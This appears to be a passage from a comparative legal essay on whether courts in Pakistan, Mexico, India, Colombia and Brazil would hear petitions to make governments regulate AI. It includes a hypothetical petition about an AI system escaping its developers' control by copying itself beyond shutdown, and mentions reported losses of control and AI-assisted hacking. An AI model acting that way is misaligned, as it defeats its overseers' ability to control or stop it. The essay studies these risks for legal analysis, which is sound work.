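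The best evidence comes from the same court. Justice Shahid Karim had been hearing a case on smog and groundwater since 2018, and he kept it going for almost two years after the 26th Amendment. In June 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Projects must not harm environment* (2026), he was still directing officials to put environmentally friendly projects first. In his 264-page final judgment, he defended the method, writing that "one order, one judgment, one decision could not serve as a magic wand". He credited the court's orders with converting every brick kiln in Punjab to a cleaner design and closing every illegal plant that turned old tyres into fuel. Like Shah's 66 per cent, these are a judge's claims about his own case, but it is much easier to check whether a kiln has been converted than whether a plan has made "progress".

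Karim's case also shows the risk of letting a case grow beyond its petition. According to the Asian Development Bank's *Haroon Farooq v. Government of Punjab & others*, the petition demanded more government action on climate change, with groundwater as a main concern. Over eight years the case became a "melting pot of ideas", in the judgment's words as reported by The Express Tribune. These included a ban on cutting trees in Lahore, which the final judgment kept, according to APP's *LHC issues detailed verdict in smog case*. The Federal Constitutional Court criticised the Karachi orders for this kind of growth, but that case began with one building, and the court might accept growth in a case that began with a broad petition. The Karachi order is also marked "not approved for reporting", which should reduce its weight as a precedent.

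Karim was due to retire on 19 August 2026, six days after he issued the judgment, according to Dawn's *LHC issues judgement in 8-year-long public litigation, reaffirms environmental directions*. A successor who wants to start something similar will face obstacles that Shah did not. Where a province has adopted the new system of constitutional benches, only judges nominated by the appointments commission can hear such petitions. The Federal Constitutional Court can also take over a case. Lawyers have to put every request in the petition or amend it later, which is awkward for a claim about AI because the models will change several times before the case ends.

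### Mexico

Pakistan mainly limited what judges can order. Mexico also made it harder to get into court, although it had widened access to the amparo as recently as 2011. Before then, a claimant generally had to show that the state had violated a right belonging to them personally. The 2011 constitutional reform let people sue over a "legitimate interest", alone or as a group. In 2018 the Supreme Court applied this rule to two residents of Tampico who challenged a park project that was destroying mangroves beside a city lagoon. The judges reasoned that people who benefit from an ecosystem may defend it, and ordered the authorities to restore the mangroves.

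An amparo traditionally protected only the person who filed it, but judges had begun to make exceptions. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled for Article 19, a free speech organisation, which complained that Congress had never regulated government advertising. The court ordered Congress to pass a law, and accepted that the order would benefit people who had not sued. A petitioner who wanted Mexico to regulate advanced AI would need a similar ruling. In 2021 a district judge, Juan Pablo Gómez Fierro, suspended President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's new electricity law for the whole industry, because he thought that exempting only the companies that had sued would distort competition.

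In Mexico's June 2024 elections, López Obrador's party, Morena, and its allies won the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution in the lower house, but fell a few seats short in the Senate. Senators who crossed over from opposition parties made up the difference. The judicial reform of September 2024 made judges stand for election and cut the Supreme Court from eleven members to nine. It also limited the protection of an amparo ruling against a law to the claimant. Congress had already banned temporary suspensions that protected other people in June. The Supreme Court can still strike down a law for everyone, but mainly through procedures that ordinary citizens cannot start. Voters chose the new judges in June 2025, with a turnout of about 13 per cent.

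In October 2025 Mexico's Congress redefined legitimate interest in the amparo law. Claimants must now show a real injury that sets them apart from other people, and a ruling in their favour must bring them a certain and direct benefit. President Claudia Sheinbaum's government said that wealthy companies and people accused of money laundering had abused the amparo to delay taxes and recover frozen funds, and that the reform would speed cases up. That abuse was real, but the stricter definition of injury also applies to claimants with no money at stake. The families who challenged the European Union's climate targets lost in 2021 because they could not meet almost the same requirement.

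Someone bringing an AI risk claim in Mexico would struggle to meet the new definition of legitimate interest, because a catastrophe would threaten everyone in much the same way and the benefit of a safety agency is uncertain. The constitution still recognises collective interests, so a sympathetic judge could interpret the definition generously. The ban on general rulings refers to laws that judges find unconstitutional, so it arguably doesn't cover a complaint that Congress has failed to pass a law. But the judges who would have to accept these arguments are now elected, and printed voting guides circulated before the 2025 election named all nine winners of Supreme Court seats.

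### Where standing is safer

Pakistan passed its 2025 amendment in less than a week. A case that needs years of court supervision can easily outlast the rules under which it began. The Public Interest Law Association's climate petition, for example, moved from Shah's bench to another after the earlier amendment.

Access to the courts is more secure in India and Colombia because their highest courts can block constitutional changes. India's Supreme Court has claimed since 1973 that it may annul amendments that damage the constitution's basic structure, and in 2015 it struck down one that gave politicians a role in appointing judges. Colombia's Constitutional Court has a similar doctrine, and in 2010 it stopped a referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term. Mexico's Congress ruled out this kind of review in October 2024 with an amendment that bars challenges to the content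 of constitutional reforms, and Pakistan did much the same a year later.

India's protection does not cover changes that judges make themselves. Judges created the rule that lets a stranger sue on the public's behalf, and a large enough bench could later narrow it without Parliament.

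## Petitions asking courts to make the state regulate AI, 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and August 2026, three petitions asking India's Supreme Court to act on AI reached Chief Justice Surya Kant. He closed them because he thought the government or the court's own administrators should deal with the subject, not because the petitioners lacked standing. Brazil's Supreme Court was more willing to intervene, and in October 2025 it gave Congress two years to pass a law protecting workers from automation.

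### Deepfakes and a licence for AI

Deepfakes are AI-made pictures, audio and videos that imitate real people. In November 2023 a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread across Indian social media. Weeks later the advocate Chaitanya Rohilla asked the Delhi High Court to make the government regulate AI and block websites that offer deepfakes. The television journalist Rajat Sharma filed a similar petition in 2024.

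Justice Manmohan, who headed the bench, doubted at first that a court could help, saying the technology was very complicated and only the government had the resources to balance all the interests. But he kept the petitions open. In November 2024, after the government said it had set up a committee on deepfakes, he told the committee to study foreign rules, hear from platforms and victims, and report within three months. By March 2025 it had consulted technology companies and others, who favoured labels on AI-made content and better enforcement of existing laws. It asked for another three months, and the court agreed.

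In October 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published draft rules on AI-generated content, which soon led the Supreme Court to close a petition by the advocate Aarati Sah. She had asked the court to order a licensing system for AI, particularly for systems that can impersonate real people, and to hold companies such as Meta and Google responsible for what appears on their platforms. Lawyers for Meta and Google told the judges that the draft rules had overtaken her petition, according to Raghuvanshi's account of the hearing. The court closed the case on 4 December 2025, as Bawa (2025) reported in *Govt Already Addressing Misuse Of AI-Generated Content*.

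The judges got their information about the government's progress from the companies that Sah wanted the government to regulate. The Law Advice's *Supreme Court Closes PIL On AI Misuse* quotes the order, in which the judges name the two companies' lawyers and record the lawyers' assurance that the government was "meaningfully engaging with stakeholders". The draft was about six weeks old.

The government's work on deepfakes also did not include the licensing system the petitioner had asked for. The final rules of February 2026 require platforms to label AI-made content and take down unlawful material within three hours of an official order. These measures deal with fakes that already exist, whereas a licensing system would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The court did not decide whether the constitution required such a system.

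In early 2025 the advocate Bhavna Sharma asked the Delhi High Court to order the government to block DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, on privacy grounds. The judges remarked that AI was a dangerous tool in anybody's hands, Chinese or American, and refused to bring the hearing forward.

### A list of the government's own systems

Narendra Kumar Goswami, an advocate who argued his own case, was concerned that the government had no comprehensive law for officials' use of AI systems that can affect people's access to food, wages, pensions and health benefits, according to the Free Press Journal, a Mumbai newspaper. He also objected to unregulated AI in policing and surveillance. In his view, using AI without a law, human oversight and a right to an explanation violated the constitutional rights to equality, free speech, work and life.

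His requests would have amounted to a national AI law, as Shrivastava (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*. He wanted the court to order:

- an expert committee, including people nominated by the court, to write guidelines within three months that would have the force of law until Parliament acted;
- a public inventory of the AI systems already used in welfare, predictive policing, facial recognition and content moderation, with impact assessments and independent bias audits, all within six weeks;
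- a halt to new or much larger high-risk systems in the meantime, unless officials gave people notice, reasons and a review by a human being;
- immediate steps towards an Act of Parliament.

At the hearing on 13 August 2026, the judges asked Goswami, "Tell us what can we do," according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Pushes Authorities to Shape Clear AI Ethics Guidelines*. By then he had narrowed his case to one request, a sworn government statement disclosing the high-risk AI systems its ministries used or planned to use. He wanted it to include each system's purpose, supplier, legal basis and safeguards.

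According to Shrivastava, Kant said the court could not deal with the petition because the issue was highly technical ("We are not the experts") and a matter of policy. The bench noted that Goswami had already sent the government his proposals in February. It closed the case without giving an opinion on the merits and let him send officials a copy of his petition as well.

### How good are the two reasons?

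Indian judges have sometimes handled matters outside their expertise by appointing people to investigate or advise them. Bhagwati sent lawyers and a researcher to the quarries, and in 2012 the court appointed six scientists to advise it on genetically modified crops. In 2021, after reports that the Israeli spyware Pegasus had targeted Indian journalists and politicians, the Supreme Court named three technical experts to examine the phones and a retired judge to oversee them. Goswami had proposed a committee of experts, so the judges would not have had to write the guidelines themselves.

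The policy argument is stronger, at least against Goswami's original requests. A state that uses software to catch benefit fraud has to decide how many honest claimants it is willing to cut off by mistake, and elected politicians should normally make that choice. The judges who wrote the *Vishaka* guidelines had a treaty to draw on and the government's consent. Goswami had neither, and the guidelines he requested would have covered everything from pensions to social media. Nobody outside the government was a party either, which is where Bhuwania's criticism of public interest litigation in Delhi begins.

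Neither reason explains why the court refused Goswami's one remaining request. Ministries know what software they have bought, and a judge can ask them for a list without taking a view on AI policy. In 1979 Bhagwati asked Bihar for a year-by-year chart of its prisoners before he decided what the state should do about them. The Pegasus inquiry does suggest that such a request could fail in practice, since its experts reported in 2022 that the government had not cooperated. But the judges in Goswami's case did not give that as a reason.

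Goswami might have done better with a case about people who had already been harmed. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state of Telangana to recheck about 1.9 million ration cards it had cancelled over several years, after the activist S. Q. Masood complained that officials had relied on computer matching without visiting the families. A court can easily defend that order because it required officials to find out whether poor people were entitled to cheap rice, not to regulate algorithms.

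### Brazil's deadline for Congress

Brazil's 1988 constitution promises workers "protection in the face of automation, as provided by law", but Congress never passed the law. In 2022 the country's prosecutor general filed a direct action of unconstitutionality by omission, a procedure for claiming that lawmakers have failed to pass a law the constitution requires. Only certain officials and organisations may file one, such as the president, state governors, political parties and national unions.

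Both chambers of Brazil's Congress replied that they had been working on the subject, and the lower house listed fifteen bills, the oldest from 1988. In *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73* (2025), decided on 9 October 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court (the Supremo Tribunal Federal) unanimously held that pending bills do not excuse a failure to legislate. One judge found that the most recent bill had been awaiting committee consideration since May 2023.

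Sah lost her case because of draft rules, but Brazil's Congress lost even though it had drafts. The delay was six weeks in Sah's case and 37 years in Brazil's, so the two courts do not necessarily disagree about the principle. Brazil's constitution also requires Congress to legislate, which was more useful to the judges than the long delay because they did not have to derive the duty from the right to life. No comparable clause in India, Pakistan or Colombia mentions AI or automation.

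The judges disagreed about whether to set a deadline. Luís Roberto Barroso, who wrote the leading opinion, did not want one. Like Kant, he thought that courts may not be best placed to decide complicated technical questions, and he feared unpredictable side effects. He also warned that the court could do nothing once the deadline passed. Flávio Dino proposed 18 months, saying that Congress was in a "deliberative crisis" and that a push from the court would help debate. Most judges wanted a deadline, so Barroso and the three who agreed with him accepted 24 months.

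It is unclear what will happen if Congress misses the deadline. One judge wrote that the court could then decide the matter itself, but the formal decision did not include this. In an earlier case about extra pay for arduous work, the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2024) described a similar deadline as a reasonable guide, not a time limit. The minutes of the automation decision appeared on 22 October 2025, according to a regional labour court's bulletin (TRT-3, 2025). If the Supremo Tribunal Federal counts from that date, as it did in the earlier case, Congress has until October 2027.

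Brazilian judges do sometimes make rules where Congress has not. In June 2025 the same court set new rules on when social media companies are liable for their users' posts, to apply until Congress legislates, and Dino cited that ruling as a step forward. Ordinary Brazilians can also file a *mandado de injunção* if a missing law prevents them from exercising a constitutional right. In 2007 the court used such cases to let public servants strike under the law that covers private companies.

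The judgment would help a claimant seeking restrictions on AI much less than the result suggests. Barroso reasoned that the constitution also protects free enterprise and encourages technology, so protection against automation "cannot mean limitations on technological progress". The protection he had in mind was retraining and support for people who lose their jobs. A lawyer defending the government against a claim for limits on advanced AI would quote him.

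### Claims that relied on rules already in force

Claimants in some Latin American cases have won court orders about software, but they asked for less than Sah or Goswami did, and existing law supported their claims.

In Buenos Aires, police cameras compared the faces of people on the street with a list of wanted suspects. The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, a digital rights group, filed an amparo. In 2022 Judge Elena Liberatori ruled that the city had run the system without the oversight that its own law required. An appeals court agreed in 2023 and barred the city from restarting the system until the oversight bodies were working and somebody had checked the software for discrimination. Goswami wanted roughly the same safeguards for all high-risk government AI. The Argentine judges could order them for one system because the city's legislature had already created the oversight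 bodies.

In 2025 Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled for Juan Carlos Upegui, a legal scholar who had used the right of access to public information to request the source code of CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app. Under India's Right to Information Act, Goswami could ask ministries for details of their AI systems and appeal each refusal. This would be slower than getting one affidavit from the government, and officials could refuse some requests on security grounds, but judges would not have to treat the requests as a matter of policy.

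### Rules for the judges' own AI

Indian judges were much more willing to address AI use in their own courts. On 5 December 2025, the day after the court closed Sah's case, Kant heard a petition by Kartikeya Rawal about AI use in the judicial system. Rawal's lawyer said that AI tools were inventing precedents, that some of these had appeared in judgments, and that lower courts had begun to cite Supreme Court decisions that did not exist. Kant accepted that the danger was real. According to DT Next's *SC declines PIL on regulating AI use in judiciary*, he answered that lawyers and judges must check their sources, that judicial academies were already teaching this, and that the court could deal with the rest "on the administrative side". He invited Rawal to email his suggestions, and Rawal withdrew the petition.

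Six months later the court's AI committee published a draft of the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), dated 3 June, and asked for comments by 20 June. The draft addresses invented precedents. Under it, an official could not escape responsibility for a wrong decision by blaming an AI tool's "hallucination" (plausible but false output). It also contains versions of much of what Goswami wanted for the rest of the state.

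| Subject | What Goswami wanted for the government | What the draft would require in courts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A public inventory of AI systems | A register in each court of approved systems, their suppliers, audits and incidents |
| Checks before use | An impact assessment of each system | A technical and ethical impact assessment before approval |
| Checks during use | Independent bias audits | Technical, legal and ethical audits at least once a year |
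| Human control | A named officer responsible for the final decision | A judge decides every case, and AI output is only advice |
| Expert body | A committee with members nominated by the court | A permanent body of judges, a ministry official and specialists |
| New systems | No new high-risk systems until safeguards exist | A presumption in favour of responsible use |

The last row shows the biggest difference. The draft's principles include "Innovation over Restraint", and a court would have to give written reasons for refusing to allow an AI tool. But some of the draft's bans have no exceptions. Courts could not use AI to score the likelihood that an accused person will flee or commit another crime, or to judge whether a witness is credible.

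When Goswami's case came up in August, Kant called these rules very comprehensive and cited them as evidence that the judiciary had already regulated its own use of AI well. Under the June draft, the rules would take effect only on dates chosen by the chief justices of the Supreme Court and the High Courts.

Kant disclaimed expertise on AI soon after his own court had drafted detailed rules on it, but the two positions are consistent. The Supreme Court runs its own registry, and no minister has a competing claim to decide how judges write judgments. Judges also know what goes wrong when a judgment cites a case that does not exist, but they know far less about predictive policing. The draft does undermine the idea that AI is too technical for a court to write sensible rules about, because the committee provided for computer scientists and security specialists in the new structure.

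Courts elsewhere in these regions did much the same, sometimes without being asked. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, heard a tutela over medical fees and transport for an autistic child. He asked ChatGPT questions about the case and included the answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in its judgment T-323 of 2024 and found that he had not violated the right to a fair trial, because the chatbot had not replaced his own reasoning. It set out principles for all judges who use AI, such as disclosing its use, checking the results and protecting private data. It also gave the council that administers the judiciary four months to issue guidelines, which the council did in December 2024. Although the same court had supervised aid for millions of displaced people, it did not tell the government to regulate AI outside the judiciary.

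In Pakistan, Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, the judge in *Leghari*, addressed judges' use of AI in April 2025 while deciding a dispute between private parties, *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*. He wrote that AI could help judges with research and drafting but must not replace their judgment, and asked the committee of senior judges that sets judicial policy to produce guidelines. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, had adopted detailed rules a month earlier.

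### No petition about catastrophe

None of these petitioners appears to have raised catastrophic AI risk. Rohilla, Sharma and Sah complained about impersonation, Rawal about invented precedents, and Goswami about pensions, policing and surveillance. Whether Goswami counted a system as "high-risk" depended on whether officials used it in ways that affect people's rights, so his petition would not have covered an AI model that could help a terrorist design a virus unless a ministry was using it. The petitioners also do not seem to have relied on the developers' own warnings, which are the main evidence in the Californian lawsuit.

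The Brazilian judges came closest to addressing AI risk, although the prosecutor general had sued over jobs. Dino ranked automation with climate change among the most important legal questions of our time, because both concern "the subsistence of the human being". He called the law "the instance of no", the institution that has to refuse when society is heading into folly. But he was speaking about machines replacing human intelligence at work, and the remedies he discussed were training and benefits.

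Barroso wrote in his opinion that AI's risks were high, some immediate and others long-term, and then turned to employment. In the courtroom he recalled that a thousand leading scientists had once asked for a moratorium on AI research. This was presumably the open letter of March 2023, whose signatories wanted a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, partly because they feared losing control of civilisation. "Do you know what happened, Minister Flávio Dino? Nothing," Barroso said. Nobody had stopped, he explained, because companies and countries were in a race, and he thought it naive to believe that a court could limit the technology. He was the only judge to mention the warning, and he used it to argue that judges should expect little from trying to slow AI down, without discussing whether the scientists might be right.

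### What a disposal leaves open

Kant's bench disposed of, or closed, Goswami's petition "at this stage" and expressly gave no opinion on the merits. It therefore did not decide whether the government's use of AI is lawful, whether people have a right to an explanation, or whether courts may order an inventory. The order set no binding precedent for other courts, and Kant's remark about policy was only a comment during the hearing.

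The rule against bringing the same dispute to court twice also applies less strictly here. In *Daryao v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the rule covers constitutional petitions only if the earlier court decided the merits. Goswami could therefore return with evidence that officials had ignored him, or go to a High Court. Rawal is in a weaker position, because in India a petitioner who withdraws without permission to file again often cannot bring the same claim later. Other people can still bring either claim in their own cases.

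The order gave Goswami little to take back to the government, however. It gave the government "liberty" to consider his suggestions for taking appropriate measures, but set no date for a reply, required no report and scheduled no further hearing. He had already sent his proposals in February, and six months later, after a Supreme Court hearing, he was again waiting for the same officials to answer. When India's judges wanted results from the Central Bureau of Investigation in the 1990s, or on school lunches in 2001, they kept the case open and checked what officials had done.

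Sah's position is slightly better. The judges closed her petition because the government was drafting rules, and those rules are now in force without a licensing system. A new petitioner could argue that the reason for closing the case no longer applies to licences. The government would probably answer that it considered licensing and chose labels, and the judges would then have to decide whether they can review that choice.

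## Would a petition on catastrophic AI risk be heard in December 2026?

Nobody in India, Pakistan, Colombia or Brazil appears to have asked a court what the state would do in an AI catastrophe. Suppose that in December 2026 a citizen of each country files the same petition. Each says her government is unprepared for attackers who use AI to black out the power grid, paralyse the banks or design a disease, and for an AI system that escapes its developers' control, for example by copying itself to computers they cannot switch off. Without seeking any ban, each asks the judges to make her government disclose the plans it has and write whatever is missing within six months.

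The petitioner should avoid claiming that no plan exists, because a government lawyer could make her look careless by producing a single emergency manual. All four governments have teams that respond to cyberattacks, and since 2014 India has had a national centre for protecting the computers behind its power, banking and telecoms. It would be safer to argue that the existing plans ignore the risks AI adds, and she should first file a freedom of information request to check this.

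### Who may file

| Country | Route | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| India | Petition to the Supreme Court (Article 32) or a High Court (Article 226) | Any member of the public acting in good faith, under a rule the judges made |
| Pakistan | Petition to the Federal Constitutional Court (Article 175E) | "A person", on a question of public importance |
| Pakistan | Petition to a High Court (Article 199) | "Any aggrieved person" without another adequate remedy |
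| Colombia | Tutela (Article 86) | A person whose own fundamental right is under threat, or someone acting for them |
| Colombia | Popular action (Article 88) | Anyone |
| Brazil | Abstract constitutional action (Article 103) | Listed officials and organisations |
| Brazil | Civil public action (a 1985 law) | Prosecutors, public defenders, governments and established associations |

Standing would give the petitioner the least trouble in India. Chief Justice Kant did not turn away any of the three recent AI petitioners for lack of standing, and the rule on general public injury is meant for dangers to everybody. The government might call her a publicity seeker, but that charge would be weak against a petition that asks for a plan and no money.

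In Pakistan, the Federal Constitutional Court is easier to petition than a High Court but less sympathetic. A High Court judge in Lahore would ask how a petitioner is "aggrieved" when her neighbours face the same danger. Lawyers could address this by choosing the right petitioner, such as a dialysis patient who would die in a long blackout. The Federal Constitutional Court doesn't require petitioners to show that they are aggrieved, but its judges have already criticised cases that grow into "continuous mandamus".

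In Colombia, a popular action would probably suit a petitioner much better than a tutela, the route most Colombians would think of. The Amazon plaintiffs' tutela succeeded by only four votes to three, even with official deforestation figures to show that the threat was real. Law 472 of 1998 lets anyone file a popular action to prevent harm as well as to stop it, and the shared rights it protects include security and the prevention of disasters that are "technically foreseeable". The petitioner must first ask the responsible authority to act and usually give it 15 days to answer, which also gets her a written statement of what the government has done. But popular actions can be slow. When Colombia's highest administrative court ordered the clean-up of the Bogotá River in 2014, the case had begun more than a decade earlier.

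Brazil is the exception to the region's reputation for open courts. In an abstract action, the Supreme Court decides whether the state is obeying the constitution, without needing a particular victim. Article 103 limits these actions to the president, the leadership of each house of Congress, state governors and legislatures, the prosecutor general, the national bar association, parties with a seat in Congress, and national unions and trade bodies. An ordinary citizen would need one of them to bring her case.

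A party needs only one member of Congress to sue in the Supreme Court. In 2020 four parties sued over the government's failure to use the country's Climate Fund, and in 2022 the Court ordered the government to keep the fund running. She could also take the idea to an association, because the 1985 law allows associations that have existed for at least a year and work on the subject to sue in the ordinary courts over interests that belong to the whole public.

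### Does the right to life cover a disaster that has not happened?

The right to life in India's and Pakistan's constitutions only bars the state from depriving people of life except according to law. Judges added a duty to protect life, mostly in cases about existing dangers such as quarry dust or a polluted river. A government lawyer would argue that this duty cannot cover every imaginable disaster. The lawyer could ask why a state that must prepare for runaway AI need not also prepare for an asteroid or a solar storm, and who would decide which comes first.

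The objection would be strong if the petitioner wanted the government to spend heavily on one danger, but it is weaker against a request for a plan, because planning costs little and is how officials decide what to put first. She could also rely on *Shehla Zia*, in which Pakistan's Supreme Court required precaution against a harm that nobody had proved.

Her best text on this point comes from the United Nations. All four countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life. In 2018 the UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, published General Comment 36 on that right. General Comment 36 tells states to make contingency plans, when necessary, for natural and man-made disasters, such as radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". An AI-enabled attack on the power grid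 is very close to the cyberattack example. The list doesn't include an AI system that escapes control, but it is only illustrative.

The comment does not bind national judges, and a government could use the words "when necessary" to argue that it need not act. But Indian judges drew on a treaty for the *Vishaka* guidelines, and Colombian judges have to interpret rights in line with the human rights treaties their country has ratified.

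A Colombian precedent would also hurt the petitioner's case. In judgment T-719 of 2003, on people whom armed groups might attack, the Constitutional Court said that a risk entitles a person to special protection from the state if it is specific to that person, concrete, present and serious, among other requirements. A danger that faces more than 50 million Colombians equally is not specific to anyone. This is another reason to prefer the popular action, which protects shared interests and so doesn't depend on that test.

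Brazil has the clearest duty of the four. Article 21 of its constitution makes the federal government responsible for planning and promoting "permanent defence against public calamities". Article 196 requires health policies that reduce the risk of disease, so it covers an engineered epidemic before anyone falls ill. Article 225 requires the state to control techniques that carry a risk to life, though it appears in a chapter on the environment. The government would point out that Article 21 specifically names droughts and floods, and that it gives the federal government a power without giving citizens a right. The petitioner would reply that a power only the federal government holds is useless if the federal government need not use it. A lawyer could argue either side respectably, but this is a far better starting point than a right to life alone.

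### What each government has already promised

Leghari won largely because his government had written down what it would do and by when. National AI policies are the obvious place to look for similar promises.

India's text comes closest to describing catastrophic AI risk. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a government committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, sort AI risks into six kinds. One is "loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety", and another includes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The guidelines recommend human review of AI decisions at critical points, and suggest automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading. They also recommend a national database of AI incidents and simulation exercises to anticipate future problems.

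None of this is a commitment. The committee only makes recommendations, and it prefers voluntary measures to binding ones. It says that India needs no separate AI law at this stage, given the current assessment of the risks. Its action plan divides the work into short, medium and long term but gives no dates. The closest it comes to a deadline is saying that the IT ministry "may" publish a compliance schedule in the next nine to twelve months. That period ended in November 2026, but a court cannot enforce it because "may" does not oblige the ministry to publish anything.

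The Indian guidelines are more useful to the petitioner as an admission, because the government cannot easily call loss of control science fiction after publishing them. They would also help the government. PIB, its press office, lists an AI Governance Group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute among India's new institutions, and the government's lawyer would tell the court that these bodies are dealing with the matter. The Supreme Court closed Aarati Sah's petition on the strength of draft rules alone.

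The *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) from Pakistan's Ministry of IT & Telecom uses stronger language. It says the government will ensure human oversight of critical AI operations and "mandate lifecycle evaluations and impact assessments of high-impact AI systems, like advanced models". It promises a public register of the AI systems that public bodies use, which is much of what Narendra Kumar Goswami wanted from the Indian government. It also promises work with researchers to prevent malicious uses of AI.

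The policy ends with a table of 26 tasks with deadlines, the sort of list that Shah enforced in *Leghari*, but most of the tasks concern training, scholarships, research funding and computing power. Only three belong to the part of the policy on security, and one of those is a target for contributing 50 AI models a year to open platforms. The table omits the policy's promises about advanced models and human oversight, and it contains no emergency plan. The policy is also careless with its numbers, aiming to help 20 companies test AI under supervision by 2027 in one place and 50 in another.

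One of the three security tasks could still get her a hearing. The government was to set up an AI Directorate for the responsible use of AI "by 2026", so by the new year a judge could fairly ask where it is. The policy puts the Directorate under a data protection commission but refers to the data protection law as a draft. According to ProPakistani's *Govt Forms Pakistan’s First-Ever AI Council to Guide Policy, Funding* (2026), in February the ministry was still collecting nominations for the AI Council that is supposed to oversee everything else. A court could order the government to finish setting up both bodies, but she would still not have a plan for catastrophic AI risk.

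Colombia has the most enforceable document. CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), which the president and his ministers approved on 14 February 2025 as the country's economic and social policy council, contains 106 actions running to 2030, at a cost of about 479 billion pesos. Each names a responsible body and a period. Several concern her subject:

- During 2025 the IT ministry, with the defence ministry, the military command and others, had to produce a technical model of the minimum digital security capacities needed against AI-related threats.
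- By the end of 2026 the IT ministry has to update the national digital security model, with recommendations for private companies.
- By 2028 it has to issue standards for reporting AI security incidents, so that every public body can monitor its own.

The deadline for the 2025 model has already passed. If a petitioner asks the ministry for a copy and it cannot produce one, she will be in much the same position as Leghari, because she can point to a named official who was given a task in writing and missed the deadline.

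Even a complete victory would give her only part of what she wants. The policy's risk measures also cover jobs, privacy, intellectual property, discrimination and mental health, but none deals with an AI system that escapes control or a disease designed with a model's help. A CONPES document does not bind ministries as a statute would, and a new government can write another. Colombia has had a new government since August 2026, and Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) reported that month that AI regulation was on the government's agenda and before Congress.

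Colombia's Congress has not passed an AI law that petitioners could rely on. On 19 June 2026 it shelved a bill that combined more than thirteen AI proposals, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*, and a month later at least three new general bills were moving separately. Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, complained that Congress had let the combined bill die without a debate or a vote.

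In Brazil, a petitioner would have no adopted text on AI safety to cite. In December 2024 the Senate passed bill 2338/2023, which would impose duties on AI systems according to their risk. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, said that the text was still being prepared and depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

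The Brazilian Supreme Court's automation ruling would not help a petitioner much, because the constitution calls for a law on automation but not for one on AI safety. Three years of delay on the AI bill is therefore not plainly a breach. The government's AI investment plan for 2024 to 2028 is worth about 23 billion reais, of which only about 100 million is for regulation and governance.

### An older promise in the disaster laws

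A petition may have a stronger basis in disaster law than in AI policy. All four countries have disaster laws, and these impose firmer duties than anything their governments have written about AI.

India's Disaster Management Act of 2005 requires a national plan for disasters, which it defines as catastrophes or grave occurrences from natural or man-made causes, including accident and negligence. For ten years the government did not write the plan. In 2016, in a drought case brought by the campaign group Swaraj Abhiyan, the Supreme Court ordered it to produce one "at the very earliest". The government published the plan three weeks later. A petitioner could therefore ask a much smaller question than Goswami did, namely whether the required plan covers AI-enabled attacks and AI accidents.

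Pakistan passed a similar act in 2010. The 2012 disaster laws of Colombia and Brazil would help a petitioner even more when the risk is uncertain, because both apply a version of the precautionary principle to disasters in general. Under Brazil's law, doubt about the risk of a disaster is no obstacle to preventive measures. In either country, she would not have to persuade a judge to borrow the principle from environmental law.

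Legislators were surely thinking of floods, earthquakes and chemical plants, and a government lawyer would say so. The Colombian law also covers man-made events only if nobody intended them, so an AI system that escaped its developers might count as a disaster, while a terrorist attack using the same system would not. But the definitions are broad in all four countries, and a court that asked for another chapter in an existing plan would be enforcing a decision that parliament had already made. Such a case seems to me better suited to routine claims about emergency planning than to sweeping claims about AI, which I think don't belong in it.

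### What she could file as evidence

In *Leghari* and the Amazon case, the defendants had published the climate and forest data themselves, so they could hardly dispute it. Her file would look quite different:

- *The International AI Safety Report.* Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, leads this review of the research, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have supported it. The second edition appeared in February 2026. Its writers judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways.
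- *Developers' own reports.* In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. That November it reported that hackers, whom it believed the Chinese state had sponsored, had used its AI against about 30 organisations. She could add the losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California's attorney general.
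- *Expert estimates.* In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.
- *Attacks at home.* Ransomware forced a leading public hospital in Delhi to work on paper for about two weeks in 2022. A cyberattack disrupted the National Bank of Pakistan in 2021. In 2023 an attack on a technology supplier hit Colombia's health ministry and its courts, which had to suspend legal deadlines. In 2025 thieves took hundreds of millions of reais by breaking into a company that connects Brazilian banks to the instant payment system.

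Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are the weakest evidence in the file, although campaigners often put them first. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts put it at 0.38 per cent. A judge has nothing to check either forecast against, whereas a Colombian judge could check how many hectares of forest had been cleared. Only around 15 per cent of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey replied.

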